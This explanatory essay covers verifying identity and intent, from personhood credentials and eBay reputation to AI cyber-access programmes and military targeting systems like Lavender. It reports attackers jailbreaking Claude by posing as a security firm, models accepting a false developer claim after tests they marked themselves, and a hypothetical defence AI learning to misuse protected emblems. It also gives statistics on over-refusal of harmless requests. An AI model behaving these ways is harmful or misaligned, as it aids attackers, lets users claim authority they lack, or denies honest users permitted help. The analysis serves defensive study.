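Some services don't need to know who a user is, only that he is a person and doesn't control many other accounts. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a credential that would prove this. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder would use a different pseudonym on each service, so neither the services nor the issuer could connect his activities. A service could ban a pseudonym permanently, but it couldn't warn other services about the person behind it.

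World ID, which launched in 2023 and expanded to the United States in 2025, is the best-known working system of this kind. A device called the Orb photographs people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. The European Union has also required its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets let people prove a single fact, such as that they are over 18, without revealing their names. The checks that Reddit and X introduced in 2026 are more limited because they apply only to accounts that look suspicious.

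A personhood credential doesn't stop its holder from selling it, lending it or letting an AI system act under it. It mainly limits large-scale abuse. If people will rent out their credentials for $20 each, a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts has to find 10,000 willing people and pay them $200,000, while a fraudster who needs only one account can use his own credential for free.

### Reputation and certification on eBay

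A receiver can also believe people who have something to lose by lying. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) compares this kind of assurance with third-party certification in the sale of Pokémon cards on eBay, where a card's value depends on its condition, which buyers can't inspect online. The study uses 960,029 fixed-price listings from 60,386 sellers, collected between June and December 2025.

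Sellers in 4% of the listings had paid a grading company to certify the card. In 33%, they described its condition themselves, with words such as "near mint", and in the other 63% they made no claim. The researchers measured reputation from each seller's buyer feedback and matched each card to its market price.

Sellers were more likely to have expensive cards certified. Those with strong reputations relied on their own descriptions instead of certification more often than those with weaker reputations did, especially for cheap cards. The researchers estimated that each extra point on their reputation scale raised the sale price, relative to the market price, by about 8% for self-described cards and lowered it by about 7% for certified cards.

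Their model explains most of this pattern. Suppose that a card in top condition is worth *V* and one in poor condition is worth nothing, and that a share *π* of cards are in top condition. A card with no claim sells for *πV*. A seller with reputation *ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, loses *φρ* if he lies about a card. Lying doesn't pay as long as

*V* < *φρ* / (1 − *π*).

Certification costs *c*, and sellers of good cards prefer it when

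*V* > (*φρ* + *c*) / (1 − *π*).

The next table uses the paper's values for the model, with one unit set at $100. Here *π* is 30%, the fee is $20 and the largest possible loss of reputation is $50.

| Seller's reputation | Buyers can fully believe the seller's own claim | They can partly believe it | Sellers of good cards pay for certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below $7 | $7 to $36 | Above $36 |
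| 0.5 | Below $36 | $36 to $64 | Above $64 |
| 1 | Below $71 | $71 to $100 | Above $100 |

A free claim can be credible, but only up to a value that depends on what the seller would lose. Certification gives newcomers a way to start. In the model, sellers without a reputation can't make believable claims, so they may never build a reputation without certification.

The study's data come from a single point in time, so it can't show that reputation caused these choices, and nobody has tested the prediction about newcomers by following sellers over time. The data include sellers' claims and the prices buyers paid, but not whether the cards matched their descriptions. The model doesn't predict the lower prices for certified cards from reputable sellers. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that these sellers accept smaller margins to sell more.

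The model holds only if the person making the claim will suffer the loss of reputation. A thief who has taken over a respected account won't, and neither will a seller who plans to retire next week. For them, *φρ* is effectively zero, even though buyers still see an excellent score.

### Guarantees, deposits and vouching

Someone without a reputation can signal that they are trustworthy by offering something that would be unprofitable for a cheat to offer. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) gives the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee, which a dealer in bad cars couldn't afford. The paper's model concerns people who differ in how long they expect a relationship to last. If an honest deal earns 10, while cheating earns 20 and ends the relationship, a person who expects five deals will earn 50 by staying honest.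 That person will still gain if they must first give the receiver a gift that costs between 20 and 50, but a person who plans to cheat once will lose money.

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held, but letting people send costly signals didn't increase trust overall, and sometimes reduced it. They think this was because many people with a selfish reason to cheat stayed honest. Demanding costly signals may therefore do more harm than good where most people are already trustworthy.

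A *deposit* is less wasteful than a gift because honest people get it back. If cheating is worth 10 and the receiver catches half of all cheats, a deposit of more than 20 makes cheating unprofitable. But some honest people can't spare the money even for a while, and those who can have to trust the receiver to return it.

*Vouching* puts somebody else's standing at risk. Suppose a member of a site can invite a newcomer, but loses her account, worth 50 to her, if the site catches the newcomer cheating. If the chance of that is 40%, her expected loss is 20, so she shouldn't vouch for a cheat who offers her less. She has to lose something she values, because otherwise mimics can vouch for one another from accounts they don't mind losing. Kido and Ohtsubo mention a harsher form among medieval Mediterranean traders, who all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. Vouching is easy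 for honest people who have friends inside, but it can shut out those who don't.

### Why proof of identity does not prove intent

A credential can establish who someone is but not what they intend now, because intent can change after the credential is issued. An employee who passed every background check may lose his savings, quarrel with his manager or accept a bribe a year later, and his pass will still open the door. If 2% of credential holders turn dishonest each year, nearly 10% of those who got theirs five years ago will be dishonest, even if all of them were honest at the time.

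Some people also have bad intentions from the start and nothing in their record to show it. A taxi licence proves that a driver is a real taxi driver, but real taxi drivers have attacked passengers. The licence still protects passengers, because a driver whose photograph and number are on display knows that the police could find him, so he has more to lose by attacking someone. Proof of identity therefore affects intent mainly by making punishment more likely.

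This protection is weak against people who don't fear punishment, such as someone who expects to die in an attack or to leave the country before they can be punished. Renewing credentials more often helps only if the new check can detect what has changed.

### Limiting the harm instead

No credential can show what someone will do next, so a receiver may do better to limit what anyone can do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes advice for police, notes that taxi regulators sometimes require a bulletproof screen between driver and passengers. The screen works whatever a passenger intends, so the driver has less need to judge that intent correctly.

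Online, the simplest equivalent is a cap on what each account can do. A dishonest user can take at most roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before the receiver notices. With a limit of $5,000 a day and ten days to detection, that is $50,000. Lowering the limit to $100 reduces it to $1,000. If better records also cut detection to two days, he can take at most $200, which is less than the $300 price of a stolen account. The limit then removes the reason to cheat as well as reducing the harm.

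Banks also tie authorization to a specific transaction. Anderson's banks make him calculate a code from the account number of anyone he pays for the first time, so a stolen login isn't enough to send money to a new payee. The code covers only the last four digits because customers would make too many mistakes with longer numbers.

*Logging*, or keeping a record of what each user does, helps the receiver detect harm and prove who did it. Logging makes penalties possible, but it also records the activities of everyone who did nothing wrong. Limits hinder honest people with unusually large needs, and a mimic can avoid them by spreading the work over many accounts. Limits also fail when a single permitted act can do enormous damage, which is a problem for both banks and AI developers' verified-access programmes.

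### Comparing the options

| Measure | What it establishes | Cost to honest people | Privacy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing questions | The person can get the right answers | A few minutes; some forget or get nervous | May expose personal details | The mimic looks up the answers |
| Challenge and response | Something with the key is answering now | A device to carry and not lose | Replies can reveal location | Relayed reply or stolen key |
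| Identity credential | An issuer vouched for this identity | Documents, fees and delays | Often reveals a name | Theft, sale or loan |
| Personhood credential | A person enrolled, once per issuer | Enrolment, sometimes with a body scan | Can hide the name | Renting from willing people |
| Reputation | The account has behaved well so far | Years of good behaviour | Leaves a public history | Stolen account or a final fraud |
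| Vouching | Someone will risk their standing | Needs the right friends | Reveals connections | Mimics vouch for one another |
| Deposit or guarantee | The person will risk money | Ties up money | Can need few personal details | The gain exceeds the deposit |
| Limits, logging and penalties | Nothing about character; they reduce harm or the reward for it | Delays and restrictions | Logs record everyone | Many accounts, or one disastrous act |

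Combining proofs of identity, like combining cues, adds little protection if one trick defeats them all. For example, a customer on a fake banking site may hand over both her password and the code from her device. A spending limit would still cap her losses, because it doesn't depend on the bank recognising the right person.

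## Worked case: who is asking an AI model, and for what purpose

A language model usually has only the text of a conversation, some account data and perhaps a record of earlier conversations. It has to infer from these whether someone who wants help breaking into a computer is testing the owner's defences or attacking the owner.

Defending software and attacking it require the same skills. A security researcher may have to build and run a working attack (an *exploit*) to find out how dangerous a flaw is. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were new. Developers can use such results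 to repair the software, but an attacker with an ordinary account on a server could use one of the Linux exploits to take full control of it.

The hidden property has two parts: the person is a defender, and the system's owner has agreed to the test. A qualified professional who attacks a company that never hired him meets only the first condition.

### The cues and what they cost to fake

The ratings below are rough judgements based on what protects each cue, not measurements like those from Nairobi.

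| Cue | Cost of faking | What protects it | Honest people who may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated job | Almost nothing | Convention alone | Students, hobbyists, professionals who don't think to mention it |
| Stated purpose | Almost nothing | Convention alone | People who ask without explaining why |
| Wording | Almost nothing | Skill, until language models could supply it | Beginners, people writing in a second language |
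| Conversation history | Low | The time it takes to build up | New users, people who delete their history |
| Account data, such as age and payment details | Low to moderate | The price of an account and the risk of losing it | New customers, people without a bank card |

The first three cues amount to one test, because the same person types all of them and one tool can produce them together. Researchers found in 2026 that models' judgments of who is speaking depend partly on writing style, so style may affect a decision even if no designer chose it as a cue.

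A stated job can raise the probability that the person asking is an attacker. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for an exploit and 50 of them are attackers. If 60% of the honest people mention that they work in security, and every attacker claims to, then 570 honest people and 50 attackers make the claim. Attackers are 5% of everyone who asks but about 8% of those who state the job, so a model that becomes more willing to help because of the claim is adjusting in the wrong direction.

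Honest people rarely say that they want to hurt someone, so a model should take such a statement seriously, even though sensible attackers will leave it out.

### What people ask for, and how much evidence it takes

The 450 real security and privacy questions that Kim and colleagues analysed were mostly mundane. A third were requests for general knowledge, such as the meaning of a term or the answer to an exam question. Another 21% came from people having trouble with a service, many of whom wanted help appealing against a ban. About 14% were requests for the model to produce something for a security task, and 10% were about the model itself.

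Only seven of the 450 asked the model to assess or fix a weakness. The researchers' examples of these are questions a shopper might ask, such as whether an app is safe, so the sample is weak evidence about professional testers. The 31 requests that the researchers classed as harmful vary widely. Some would help a stalker, while one asked how to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled.

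Kim and colleagues found harmful requests presented as professional or educational. They also note that a scammer may ask a model to polish a fraudulent email, and the person who receives it may ask the same model for a reply that wastes the scammer's time. The researchers recommend measuring both help to attackers and refusals of honest people, because a developer who improves only one will make the other worse.

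How much evidence a model needs depends on what it is asked to provide. The next table applies the threshold rule to invented stakes, assuming that 5% of the people who make each request mean harm and that helping an honest person is worth 1.

| Request | Loss from helping an attacker | Highest acceptable chance of bad intent | Likelihood ratio the cues must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to secure a home router | 0.1 | 91% | None needed |
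| How a well-known kind of attack works | 5 | 17% | None needed |
| An exploit for a flaw that already has a fix | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| An exploit for an unfixed flaw in popular software | 1,000 | 0.1% | 53 |

Once attackers also claim to be security professionals, the typed claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1 at best as evidence of honesty. It is unnecessary for the first two requests and far too weak for the last two.

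### False identities that worked

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a false claim about identity and purpose had been used for espionage. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's model Claude by posing as a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The group's roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

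This identity earned the group some initial trust. It also gave an innocent explanation for behaviour that would otherwise have looked criminal, because testers attack computers for a living. A receiver who believes such a story will discount the evidence that should cast doubt on it.

A genuine firm would have needed permission from every target, so the claim was easy to check, but only for someone who could ask the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the discovery to the company's threat-intelligence team, which investigates misuse. The case shows that a false identity can work on a capable model, but not how often, since a company can report only the campaigns it notices.

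A model's own test can also lead it to accept a false claim. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested how five models respond to a user who falsely says that he helped to develop them. All five rejected the bare claim. Three, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2, then accepted it after a test they devised and marked themselves. Claude declined to run a test, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only what the user knew, not who he was.

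Abbas and Xu call this *self-issued authentication*. It resembles a Belfast driver's questions about local pubs, except that the driver knew the right answers. The models had no records to check the answers against, so they could judge only whether an answer sounded like something a developer would say.

The mistake seems to have given the user little. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what the verdict changed, and both replied that it gave no new access. Llama claimed to see hidden details of the system it was running on, some of which conflicted with the real set-up, but it kept refusing to reveal secrets. But a model's description of its own permissions is weak evidence, and five models are too few to show how common the problem is.

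The danger is greater for an *agent*, a model that can act through other software. If an agent writes "verified developer" in its memory, it or another program may later treat the note as fact. Abbas and Xu didn't observe this, but they recommend a rule that would prevent it. Under this rule, proof of identity has to come from outside the model, such as from a login system, and nothing said in a conversation can change what a user is allowed to do.

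### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A model that can't tell who is asking can still consider what its answer would do. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is brittle when intent is unclear, especially in security and biology, where a general answer may be safe while a more detailed one helps an attacker. Their alternative, *safe completions*, trains a model to be as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer contains.

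OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb. A model trained to give safe completions can answer without guessing which, by explaining the general principles and how to handle fireworks safely while leaving out details that would mainly help a bomber. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 in August 2025 and says it improved both safety and helpfulness, especially for requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses.

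Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, think models make both kinds of mistake because they react to alarming words instead of consequences. For instance, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. The researchers wrote 600 requests, each combining an innocent or alarming background with a question whose answer would be harmless or harmful, and tried them on twelve openly available models. The table shows four of these.

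| Model | Harmful questions answered when the background was innocent | Harmless questions refused when the background was alarming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18% | 65% |

The twelve models fell into two groups of six. Each model in the first group answered at most 22% of the disguised harmful questions but refused between 38% and 65% of the harmless ones. Each model in the second refused at most 27% of the harmless questions but answered between 57% and 84% of the harmful ones. No model did well on both, which suggests that the developers had mostly changed how cautious their models were overall, without making them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

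Wu and colleagues then trained two models on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences. On separate benchmarks, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 41% to 19%, while the share of harmless but alarming requests it answered rose from 66% to 71%. Mistral-7B answered far fewer harmful requests after training (16%, down from 76%) and slightly fewer harmless but alarming ones (68%, down from 71%). Both models are small and old, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

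A professional tester, though, may need the very details that a safe answer omits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in an internal OpenAI test in August 2026, the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. The article doesn't say whether all the requests were legitimate. Some of the gap may also reflect skill, since OpenAI trains its cyber models to be more skilled as well as less reluctant. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that honest testers can get very little advanced help from the standard model.

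Judging the answer also requires an assumption about who is asking. An exploit does harm only if someone misuses it, so a developer who decides that it is too dangerous to give out has assumed something about how many of the people asking would misuse it. The developer then applies that assumption to everyone. In signalling terms, this means accepting a pooling outcome and choosing the best single answer to give to both defenders and attackers.

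### Opening restricted abilities to verified users

A developer that wants to give defenders more access than attackers needs better evidence than users' own claims. In 2025 researchers proposed *differential access*, in which a developer shares low-risk abilities widely and reserves the riskiest for a few carefully chosen defenders. They argue for it partly because a developer can't keep determined attackers away from every capable model. Attackers may use an openly available one, steal one or build their own, so a company that withholds its tools from everyone may mainly be depriving defenders.

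By late 2026, the three leading American developers all had programmes of this kind. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. It followed Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations the company's most capable model in April, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* focuses on high-priority defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies.

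| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Limits after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | The newest models keep their standard restrictions |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Defensive work only |
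| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | A record of security work that others can confirm | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 users |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Background check on security history and ethical record | Internal security teams only, with use tracked |

For individuals, OpenAI combines an identity check with a physical security key. The check connects a real person to the account and the key protects the account afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief who learns the password still can't sign in without the key. Organisations instead go through a business check and a suitability review, after which the extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects,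 according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Anthropic's requirements favor evidence it considers hard to fake, such as entries in public registries and certification directories that it can consult itself. It warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An established testing firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with one strong proof, such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs four weaker ones: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent document from a real job. Combining these four cues is sensible because they come from different places and take separate effort to obtain.

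Most of this evidence helps show whether the applicant is a competent professional. Being credited with finding a flaw is excellent evidence of skill, but skilled attackers find flaws too. The programmes rely heavily on promises for the second part of the hidden property, permission from the system's owner. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and OpenAI's terms forbid testing a system without its owner's permission. The threat of losing access gives users a reason to keep these promises.

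A developer could sometimes check permission directly. Let's Encrypt issues a certificate only to someone who can show control of the website, such as by placing a particular code on it. An AI service could require the same proof before helping to test a site. That wouldn't help with software that anyone can download and study, and someone who had already broken into a site could pass the check.

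Verification also leaves out honest people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its more advanced tiers, so an independent researcher who builds exploits for a living may have to join a firm or go without access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but says that the latter are taking longer because of high demand. Two weeks is a long time for a company under attack. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by objective criteria, as automatically as possible. But OpenAI still sets the criteria, and says on its help pages that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

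The flaws that researchers found in Firefox and Linux show how useful these models are to defenders, but they are not evidence that the screening keeps attackers out. That depends on how many attackers apply and how many get through. For the most dangerous request in the earlier table, the evidence had to be 53 times as common among defenders as among attackers. If 60% of the defenders who want such help can pass verification, then no more than about 1% of attackers can be allowed to pass. Paid mimics could help estimate the share of attackers who would pass before a programme opens.

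### Watching what people do

Verified users may lie about their plans or change them later, so a developer can keep collecting evidence after giving them access. In an April post, OpenAI said that risk depends on the user and the "trust signals" around them as well as on the model, and asked for better visibility into how people use its tools. It warned that customers whose data it doesn't store may face limits on its more permissive models. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data to look for misuse.

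Behaviour is harder to fake indefinitely than a claim about oneself. An attacker can easily claim any job, but she can't profit or do harm without eventually attacking something, just as a spammer has to include the link that earns her money.

Authorised testers also attack systems, but only ones they have permission to attack, so a monitor needs to know the agreed limits of the job. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Once an agent has a list of permitted systems, an instruction to attack one that isn't on the list is much stronger evidence than the attack alone would be. The list has to come from someone other than the attacker, who would otherwise add her victims to it.

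Even a good monitor will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose a programme has 100,000 users, 100 of them attackers, and each month a monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and 999 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If the false alarms are random, about 11% of honest users will be flagged at least once in a year. A flag should therefore lead to human review or a temporary limit on the account, not straight to a ban.

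Monitoring also detects misuse late. A new account has little history to examine, a patient attacker can behave normally for months, and the first clear sign may be the theft itself. Monitoring suits abilities that do damage gradually over many requests. If an ability could cause a disaster in one use, the provider needs evidence of the user's identity and purpose before granting access.

### Honest people who are refused, and when to take their word

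How often current models turn away honest users depends on the request, and they seem to do so rarely when asked for everyday advice. Kim and colleagues put 270 requests for security and privacy advice to five models, ten times each. Three of the five, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, scored all the answers against checklists. The researchers averaged the three models' scores because two of them had rated their own answers highest. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10, a good score, on 98% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 did so on 94%, Claude 4.7 on 91% and the weakest model, Llama 4, on 47%. The researchers didn't count needless refusals separately, but a model that often refused ordinary questions could hardly have scored as well as the first three. Most of Llama 4's worst answers were factual mistakes.

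The 1.5% completion rate in OpenAI's test points to a serious problem for advanced work, and approval doesn't remove it entirely. Anthropic tells members of its programme that they may still have permitted work refused while it reduces false alarms. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even to Red customers, and invites them to report clearly defensive requests that its systems block.

Neither company asks for proof before helping with routine security work. Anthropic's generally available models will review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts for anyone. Demanding documents isn't worthwhile when a lie would gain an attacker almost nothing, because it would take up honest people's time and reduce their privacy while preventing hardly any harm.

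In such cases, it makes sense for a model to take what people say about themselves at face value, because context helps it give a useful answer. A network administrator who asks about a suspicious login probably wants commands to run, while a worried parent wants a plain explanation and a list of steps to take tonight. Neither has any reason to mislead the model. If someone falsely claims to be an administrator, the worst likely result is an answer they can't follow.

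A technically trivial request can still have high stakes for someone else. One person in the sample asked how to gather information about a contact, such as when the contact was online, without the contact finding out. The answer might take no skill to use, but it could help a stalker, who could make up a sympathetic explanation in one sentence. A model can safely let a user's story shape the tone and detail of an answer it would give to anyone, but it should be much more cautious about letting the story justify an answer it would otherwise withhold.

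## Worked case: telling fighters from protected people by machine

Soldiers can be killed if they believe a false claim to protected status, and they can kill people the law protects if they disbelieve a true one. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. It also protects medics, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Israel and the United States haven't joined the protocol, though both accept the basic duty to distinguish.

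What an attacker has to find out differs from one group to the next.

| Protected group | What protection depends on | Cues a machine might read | How a fighter could copy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Status, and conduct if they join the fighting | No uniform or weapon; phone and address records | Change clothes, hide the weapon |
| Medics and their vehicles | Status, and not using it to harm the enemy | Red cross, radio code, entry in a register | Paint the cross or broadcast the code |
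| Wounded fighters | Physical condition, and not fighting on | Posture, stillness, body heat | Lie down |
| Surrendering fighters | Intent, expressed through conduct | Raised hands, white flag, dropped weapon | Raise their hands |

A person's legal status often can't be seen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation that promotes the laws of war, holds that an army may attack someone with a continuous fighting role in an armed group even while he is asleep, but may attack a civilian only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting. Two men asleep in neighbouring houses can therefore look the same but have different legal status, which is why armies turn to databases.

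Some weapons already choose targets by physical cues. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that compares an object's shape, material and temperature with those of a target. It attacks if two of the three match, without needing human confirmation. Armies often build ambulances and troop carriers on the same armoured vehicle, so an ambulance could match a target on all three.

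### Why a painted cross works

Anyone can paint a red cross on a truck, so the emblem, like a police siren, depends on penalties for misuse to be credible. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading him to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or must grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. Feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status to attack is perfidy. Camouflage and decoys are lawful *ruses* because they don't abuse the law's protection. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross even if nobody is deceived or hurt.

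A commander who stages an ambush from a false ambulance risks a trial. He also endangers his own side's medics, because soldiers who survive the ambush have a reason to fire on the next ambulance they see. This second penalty doesn't depend on a court, but it falls mainly on the wounded and does little to deter a force that has no ambulances.

A small number of fakes could stop the emblem from protecting real medical convoys. Suppose that sparing a real convoy saves 10 lives and sparing a false one leads to 30 deaths. By the threshold rule used earlier for accepting applicants, sparing every convoy saves lives overall only if fewer than a quarter are false. About 33 false convoys would therefore be enough to endanger 100 real ones. The law doesn't allow soldiers to fire on ambulances because of such a calculation, but frightened soldiers may do it anyway.

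### When machines send and read the cues

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, opens with a hypothetical case. Unmanned vehicles broadcast humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy and match entries in a protected register. An enemy surveillance system classifies them as medical, and a second system does not fire on them. Minutes later the vehicles launch attack drones, which kill or injure people.

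Nobody in this case saw the convoy and trusted it, so it is unclear whether anyone's confidence was betrayed. Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) argues that perfidy requires a victim capable of belief, which current machines are not. On that reading, tricks that fool only a machine may not count as perfidy. If a human operates the weapon remotely, belief is easier to establish because the operator is deceived.

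The article she co-wrote the following year reaches a different conclusion about deliberate deception. White and colleagues say that, for legal purposes, a machine relies on a signal if the signal makes it withhold an otherwise lawful attack. They describe a *compliance paradox* in which an army's machines become easier to exploit the more reliably they hold fire when they detect protective emblems. If exploiting them were legal, armies would have a reason to build machines that ignore emblems.

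This reading rests on the purpose of the law, and a criminal court might prefer the literal words. It still seems the better reading, because a commander who programs a weapon to spare ambulances is relying on the emblem, even if he isn't watching when the weapon encounters one.

The penalty could lose much of its deterrent effect even if the law applies. A state can claim that its system learned the trick by itself, and White and colleagues expect that testing such a claim would require access to the system and knowledge of how its designers built it. Machines can also repeat a successful trick across a whole fleet. If each false convoy is worth 10 to the side that sends it and the penalty for exposure is 100, fifty convoys sent together are worth 500. Even certain exposure would then not deter that side unless the penalty grew with the number of convoys.

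Human witnesses may be unable to detect some deceptions. White and colleagues describe a signal that sounds like random noise to people but that a particular classifier mistakes for a medical convoy. The signal is an adversarial perturbation rather than an imitation, because no real ambulance sends it. White and colleagues would treat sending it as perfidy if the sender designed it to gain protection and then used that protection to attack.

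A machine might also start misusing an emblem without being told to. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, presents another hypothetical case, in which a program defends a military network and learns by trial and error to reduce successful attacks. The program might learn from its data that attackers rarely target the ICRC's computers. If it can already set up decoys, it might then disguise the network as the ICRC's. Kwik and Wiese cite no case of this happening.

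Their initial view is that the operators' ignorance would be no excuse, because the ban on misusing the emblem doesn't depend on intent. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the purpose is purely defensive, but lawyers disagree about posing as an enemy network.

Legal penalties can't deter the program, which responds only to what its designers reward. If a disguise cuts successful enemy attacks from 100 a month to 40, a program scored only on that count improves by 60 and receives no penalty for using the disguise. The designers have to add that penalty. Kwik and Wiese suggest extra training that rules out certain domains, signs and addresses, though they concede that this is difficult when a program has so many possible actions. A fixed filter on outgoing traffic could block known emblems more simply, but it would miss disguises nobody had anticipated.

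### Inferring membership from records

The best-known case of a machine inferring who is a fighter is Lavender, an Israeli system whose role is disputed. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that the system marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the results were errors. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. According to the officers, the army usually attacked these men at home, at night, with their families present.

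A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious cues include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians in a war also move often and pass phones to one another. Officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. A militant who learned of these cues could leave the group and keep his old phone. A system using them could therefore miss more militants while still implicating civilians.

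The army replied in 2024 that it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warned that Israel's digital tools might rely on faulty data and so lead to unlawful attacks.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for expected civilian casualties, revived the dispute in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the allegations and objected that nobody could verify whether the anonymous witnesses had served, which is a fair statement of the secondary trust problem. The Guardian, which produced the film, says it compared the testimony with leaked classified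 documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the military says AI has never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decide on strikes. The military also says the witnesses mostly describe early intelligence work, whereas The Guardian says that some took part in final approval. Both sides could be right that a human approved each strike, and the remaining question would be how much that human examined. The military has not said how often officers overrode AI recommendations.

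One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that a target is male catches few errors, because about half of all civilians are male.

The 10% figure is the only public error rate for Lavender, and it is weak evidence. The officers said it came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. If it applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of those people were not really members of an armed group. Gaza had roughly 2.1 million other residents, so the system would have wrongly marked about one in 570 of them. A system can classify about 99.8% of civilians correctly and still put thousands on a list of targets.

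The figure also doesn't count relatives and neighbours killed in a strike on a correctly identified man, or militants whom the system missed. It would change if the army lowered the score needed for a mark. The people who did the check may have relied on the same intelligence as the system, and so repeated some of its mistakes. Outsiders could judge better if the military published how many civilians and fighters were killed in the strikes at issue, but it hasn't.

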